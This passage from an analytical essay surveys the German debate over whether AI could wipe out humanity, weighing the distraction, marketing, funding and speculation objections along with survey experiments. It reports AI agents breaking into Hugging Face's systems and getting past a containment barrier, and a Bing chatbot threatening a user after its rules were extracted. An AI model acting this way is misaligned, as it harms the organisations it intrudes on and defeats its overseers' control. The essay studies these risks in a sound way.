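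The computer scientist Karl Hans Bläsius has warned much more strongly. His book on AI and war, published in February 2026, covers military AI, superintelligence and accidental nuclear war. Marischka (2026) quotes his main argument in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, a review for an antimilitarist association in Tübingen. Bläsius argues that if the probability of an event stays permanently above zero, the event is certain to happen eventually.

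Bläsius's conclusion follows mathematically if the world stays as dangerous as it is, but not if the risk falls fast enough. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% after a century and keeps climbing towards 100%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance over all future time is only about 2%, even though the risk never reaches zero. The argument is therefore a good reason to reduce the risk quickly, but it doesn't justify fatalism.

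### Politicians

The headline of Gaugele's *Lauterbach*, the interview in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, quotes Lauterbach as saying that AI can "very soon" develop substances that terrorists could use. Lauterbach is a doctor and became chairman of the Bundestag's research committee in 2025, so he can expect people to listen to him on the subject. His warning concerns human malice, the first of Bengio's four dangers. Politicians can act on it more easily than on loss of control, because governments already have laws on poisons, laboratories and terrorism.

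It also shows where Kersting's pizza comparison fails, since terrorists would supply the oven.

Kersting told the briefing that a German AI safety institute was under discussion at national level, and that he believed the decision to set one up had already been made. He wanted it to be based somewhere with real expertise and to work with a network of researchers elsewhere, and cited Britain's institute as a good example. Lauscher called for more independent tests, pointing out that the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in largely from OpenAI's own account, and that such accounts bring a company publicity.

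An institute like this could examine extinction risks without any politician having to say they believe in them. The research ministry has already funded the Karlsruhe project on uncontrollable AI. ITAS gave a practical reason for the project, saying that considering the risks early is essential for society to accept AI, and therefore for AI's economic success.

The question may seem less pressing in Berlin than in Washington. Geiping suggested that because Germany has no very capable systems of its own, the balance between regulation and free experiment is perhaps not its biggest problem at the moment. PauseAI, which has been contacting Bundestag offices since January, would answer that a country without such systems can still press for a treaty and has less to lose from one.

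### The public

The September headlines don't show what their readers thought. In the German surveys of 2020 and 2021, only about 6% of respondents named any ethical concern about AI, most commonly control. Those surveys took place before ChatGPT was released, and long before an AI broke into another company's computers.

The results of a newer poll would depend heavily on its wording. Far more people would probably agree that AI *could* wipe out humanity than would expect it to happen. Coxon's sentence and Hubinger's 10% differ in the same way. A question that mentions extinction also puts the idea in people's minds, so respondents may say it worries them even if they usually worry more about their jobs. To compare fear of extinction with fear of job loss, a pollster would have to ask about both in the same way and in the same survey.

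People's actions are a stricter test of their concern than their answers to pollsters. About 90 people came to the Brandenburg Gate seven weeks after local papers across the country had asked whether AI could kill everyone. Many others may have been worried but stayed at home, as people usually do.

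## Why do critics reject the extinction warning, and what is the reply?

Critics in the German-speaking countries mostly make four objections to the warning that AI could wipe out humanity. They say it distracts from the harm AI does today, that it helps AI companies, that rich donors created the debate, and that the scenarios are speculation. Experiments by researchers in Zurich give little support to the first objection, at least as a claim about individual readers. The objections about companies and donors are good reasons to check the warning carefully, but they don't show it is false. The charge of speculation is the hardest to answer, because the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into real systems support only the early steps of the argument for extinction.

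### The distraction argument

This objection predates ChatGPT. In December 2018 the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin published *Terminator wird uns nicht retten* ("Terminator won't save us") (HIIG, 2018), which argued that science fiction distracted from the legal and ethical problems AI already posed. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch now makes a similar argument about AI companies.

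Nicolas Kayser-Bril, its head of journalism, compares AI executives with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared regulation. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings on smoking directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new method, talking about enormous future harm so that present harm looks small. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and negotiating the EU's AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Warnings about the end of civilisation followed, which also implied that only the makers of AI could control it.

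Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly the order of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril writes that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

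There is a simpler explanation for the timing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that examines each premise of the distraction argument, suggests that ChatGPT caused the boom in AI investment and the boom caused more worry about extinction. Politicians may have changed their vocabulary for the same reason. The March 2023 letter also asked for new supervisory authorities and liability for damage, which would be strange requests from people trying to avoid regulation. In December 2023, while the extinction debate was still recent, the EU's negotiators agreed on extra duties for the makers of the most powerful general AI models. As Heil and von Wendt discuss, these companies would have to test their models, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

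Another German critic, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal party FDP, explains differently why the EU later went back on some of its rules. Its article *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the retreat to competition with China and the wish to cut paperwork, at a time when talk of AI safety had gone out of fashion. If so, the AI Act lost support as the extinction warning faded, roughly the opposite of what Kayser-Bril describes.

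AlgorithmWatch also makes a more philosophical objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to how longtermists weigh them. They argue that if longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, preventing it will outweigh anything that affects only people alive today, including their human rights. They think real dialogue is impossible while people reason this way.

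This is a serious criticism of longtermism, but the warning doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people alive now corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of attention on any ordinary view of ethics. The dispute is then about the 1% estimate. Loi and colleagues point out that such figures come from asking experts about something that has never happened, rather than from counting past cases, as one can with coin flips. That is true, but the same problem applies equally to anyone who thinks the danger is small. The position paper calls extinction a "low-probability" event, which is also an estimate.

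Loi and colleagues' other main complaint is that people treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to align it, not whether to build it. PauseAI, Connor Leahy and Karl von Wendt would agree, because they want people to decide against building it, and a ban would make no sense if superintelligence were inevitable.

### What the Zurich experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

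The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how serious it would be.

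None of the three samples came from a German-speaking country. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. A plus sign means that the headlines raised the rating.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
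|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. They fell only once, when people in the second experiment rated the seriousness of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance,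 and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. That experiment had no British participants, though, so such an effect remains possible in Britain.

People in all groups thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release on the study, quotes Gilardi as saying that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

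German readers might react differently, but there is no obvious reason why they would. A bigger limitation is that participants can rate every danger a ten, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open whether the warning changes what institutions discuss, fund and regulate, which is AlgorithmWatch's main concern. Testing this would require comparing how much time and money parliaments, authorities and foundations gave to problems such as discrimination before and after 2023.

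### Does the warning help AI companies?

The columnist Sascha Lobo adds a motive to the distraction argument. Reinhard Heil summarised Lobo's view in the 2024 interview with von Wendt, saying that it suits AI companies when people focus on speculative future risks because this takes attention off the present ones. According to von Wendt, Lobo has called the scientists who join in "useful idiots".

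The suspicion became common in September 2026, when the companies' own heads were issuing warnings. The left-leaning Berlin daily taz published three sceptical pieces in under three weeks. *Panikmache der KI-Firmen* (Schmollack, 2026) told readers to calm down because the panic probably had more marketing strategy than real danger behind it. Five days later, the headline of *Welle der KI-Furcht* (Drosdowski, 2026) likened AI to a house of cards. The third piece, *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* ("Yes, AI will kill us all. But not the way you think"; Sander, 2026), called the extinction claim ridiculous and said the real threat was much more immediate.

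Tim Reinboth's *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt*, published in the member-funded magazine Krautreporter, answers readers' questions about the warnings. His first answer is that readers don't have to be afraid, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has other reasons for demanding state control of AI research. But those reasons don't show whether there is something to fear. A roofer who says that a roof leaks probably wants the job, but the roof may still leak. Reinboth's next answer confirms that Anthropic is working on models that improve themselves, which is better evidence about the danger than Amodei's motives are.

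Von Wendt makes the same distinction when he asks critics to judge the arguments and not the motives. He can understand distrust of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but told Heil that more than 200 well-known scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, had also signed the May 2023 statement. He found it rather arrogant to call such people useful idiots.

This only partly answers Lobo. Useful idiots are sincere by definition, so Hinton could mean every word and still be helping the companies. But von Wendt does show that helping them has no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

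Axel Fersen of the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis doubts that AI companies benefit from the extinction warning at all. He traces the German version of the marketing objection to a June 2023 comment on netzpolitik.org, which called the hype about AI the best marketing technology companies could wish for. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("confusing warning with advertising"), replies that companies advertise superintelligence as a product but oppose the warning about it. Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" in July 2025. A month later, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a campaign network with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI. Fersen argues that the industry would be promoting the warning if it raised profits.

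His examples are good, but they don't all support the same conclusion. The industry isn't a single actor. Anthropic, for example, supported a transparency law in California that other companies disliked. A company may also tell investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful while funding politicians who won't regulate it. Altman signed the statement on extinction, and Brockman, his colleague at OpenAI, helped found the campaign network.

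Critics can fit the marketing theory to almost any behaviour, which weakens it. If a company opposes regulation, they can conclude that it never believed in the danger. But when Anthropic supported regulation, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of spreading fear to shape the rules to its advantage. A more useful test is whether a company accepts binding limits that would cost it a lot of money.

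Fersen also notes that the loudest American supporters of the marketing theory want as little regulation as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, has written that many of those who warn are "paid to be doomers". Fersen concludes that Germans who dismiss the warning as advertising are unintentionally repeating that camp's argument. But this judges an argument by its supporters, which is the mistake von Wendt objects to in Lobo. AlgorithmWatch, for instance, shares Andreessen's distrust of the warning but wants the opposite from governments.

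Some people suspected that the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a publicity stunt by OpenAI. The blogger Marcel Weiß was exasperated at having to deny this in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt") (Weiß, 2026). He quotes two posts from X. In one, the writer says that telling people a product sometimes gets out of control and commits crimes is no sales pitch. In the other, the writer points out that the theory implies either that Hugging Face lied to the police or that OpenAI thought the publicity was worth giving another company grounds for a criminal case. These objections make a staged break-in very unlikely, although OpenAI could still have described a real one flatteringly. Weiß thinks that cynical explanations distract people from looking seriously at AI's risks, so both sides now accuse each other of distraction.

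### Who paid for the debate?

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's main argument, headed "Follow the Money", is that the discussion of existential risk owes a great deal to a well-funded network close to effective altruism and did not arise organically. In its article, published about three years after ChatGPT's release, the foundation names three billionaires who put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that study the risk: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur now in prison for fraud. The foundation believes this money influenced research, public opinion and politics.

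The claim about funding is well supported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this helped people find jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the American government. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. They also report that one of its fellowships placed a specialist, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that Katz had access to an important office, but not what he advised or whether Heinrich listened.

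Campaigners can also pay to reach an audience. ControlAI, the non-profit Leahy works for, sponsored an episode of the American science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million views, about 50 times as many as Leahy's German interview on Everlast AI. There is little sign that German campaigners have that kind of money. PauseAI Germany, for example, reported no donations for 2025.

The Naumann article's best example of political influence is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The network got the bill through the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The network's opponents also have money, including the $100 million behind their campaign network.

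None of this settles whether AI could escape control, but funding does affect how to read the evidence. People who think the danger is tiny are less likely to apply for grants to study it, and donors who fear extinction are less likely to fund them. The number of researchers and papers on the risk is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the money had come from neutral sources. Individual experiments and arguments do not have this problem, because anyone can check them without knowing who paid.

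The article also calls for public disclosure of who funds research on existential risk and who advises politicians. This would be sensible whether or not the warning is true, and fairer if it also covered those who lobby against regulation.

### How speculative are the scenarios?

Heil called loss of control "still very speculative" in the 2024 interview, and the Naumann article says the same about when human-level AI will arrive and how it will work. *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik*, a brochure from the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute for the digital society, says that debates about increasingly capable computers often resemble science fiction, with promising utopias and frightening dystopias close together. The reasoning is that nobody has observed an AI that could threaten humanity, and that governments should act on what people have observed.

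One reply is that waiting to observe a disaster is a poor policy if people might not survive the first one. *Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Its title means that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious discussion, which is how people treat nuclear power stations. There still has to be some reason to think the disaster could happen, since anyone can invent one.

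Until recently that reason was almost entirely theoretical, as von Wendt admitted. That partly changed with the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents took a harmful intermediate step that their developers did not want and got past a barrier that had contained earlier models. Critics who regarded both as science fiction in 2023 can no longer reasonably do so.

The argument for extinction also requires an AI that keeps the same goal across tasks, resists correction and has the means to defeat humanity. The incident provides little or no evidence of any of these. Human criminals break into companies every day without coming close to ending humanity.

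The effect of evidence for the early steps depends on how many steps there are. With four independent steps, each at even odds, as in the earlier calculation with von Wendt's hypotheses, proof of one step raises the chance of all four from about 6% to about 12%. Someone who already took the warning seriously should then be considerably more worried, but someone who put the chance of the later steps at one in a thousand still has little reason to worry.

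The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Kontrollverlust durch KI?* alludes to Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in its headline, which mentions "the AI spirits that we summoned". Its introduction says that some people fear the end of the world and others think AI is overrated, but that above all we clearly know rather little about the technology. That ignorance is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure of either outcome, and a reason to do more research, on which von Wendt and the sceptics could agree. He told Heil that he would like more work on the exact conditions under which an AI becomes uncontrollable, so that people could define "red lines" that nobody in their right mind would want to cross. One such line might be a model copying itself to a rented server, which had not yet happened when Jonas Geiping briefed journalists in August.

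### A civil-rights group that takes the warning seriously

Stefan Hügel, a computer scientist, chairs the Humanist Union, a German civil-rights organisation that one might expect to side with AlgorithmWatch. He also heads an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. In *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“* ("My life will be quite wonderful", a line from a pop song about algorithms), he discusses surveillance, data protection, discrimination and manipulated elections at length, but he takes up most of them only after asking whether AI will replace humans.

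Hügel quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI might redesign itself faster and faster until humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could no longer compete. Hügel writes that it would probably be unwise to ignore this warning, though one may dismiss it as alarmist. He then applies Hans Jonas's principle that people should act so that genuine human life on Earth can continue. He adds that people would have to apply it early, before an AI could develop its own ethics and put its own survival first.

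Hügel's example of such an AI is weak. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its internal rules. After reports about this appeared, the chatbot called him an enemy who would have to bear the consequences. Hügel wonders whether this was a primitive form of self-awareness. But he explains earlier in the essay that such programs choose the most probable next word, and a chatbot that makes a threat it can't carry out is very different from an AI that defends itself.

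In the conclusion he returns to his organisation's usual concerns, civil rights and data protection. He writes that the risks to these are enough to worry about without immediately thinking of an overpowering technology that replaces humans. He also calls for an early-warning system and says that society must not leave this to a few large platforms. He ranks present risks first, but he doesn't ridicule the other danger or accuse anyone of inventing it. This position is rarer in the German debate than it should be.

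### Can the two concerns be combined?

Some writers go further and argue that present harms could contribute to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) claims that existing AI can make other existential risks worse through its effects on society and politics, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes control. In one path that Loi and colleagues describe, human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so can't deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as a misaligned AI. They admit that the idea needs more research, and it is no less speculative than the scenarios they criticise. But it would give someone who fears extinction a reason to support AlgorithmWatch's everyday work.

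Hügel's essay makes a more concrete link by citing warnings from Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann that automated military systems could start a nuclear war by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a report of American missiles as a false alarm and probably prevented a nuclear war. Civil-rights groups want humans to make important decisions because people are entitled to a human decision-maker, but in Petrov's case human judgement may also have saved a large part of humanity.

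Campaigners for a ban have also started to combine the concerns. According to The Decoder, the appeal against superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio signed in October 2025 lists threats to civil liberties alongside loss of control and extinction. This helps recruit supporters who care about only one of these threats, such as the American right-wing figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who also signed.

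Independent tests, liability for damage and a duty to report serious incidents are useful against both a discriminatory system and one that breaks out of its test environment. Other measures would address only one of these dangers. Hügel describes how the Dutch tax authority used software that treated dual nationality, among other things, as a sign of possible benefit fraud. Wrongful demands for repayment drove tens of thousands of families into poverty, and some people killed themselves. A ban on superintelligence would not have helped these families, because the software was far simpler than any chatbot. A rule against such software also would not stop a company from building an AI that nobody can control.
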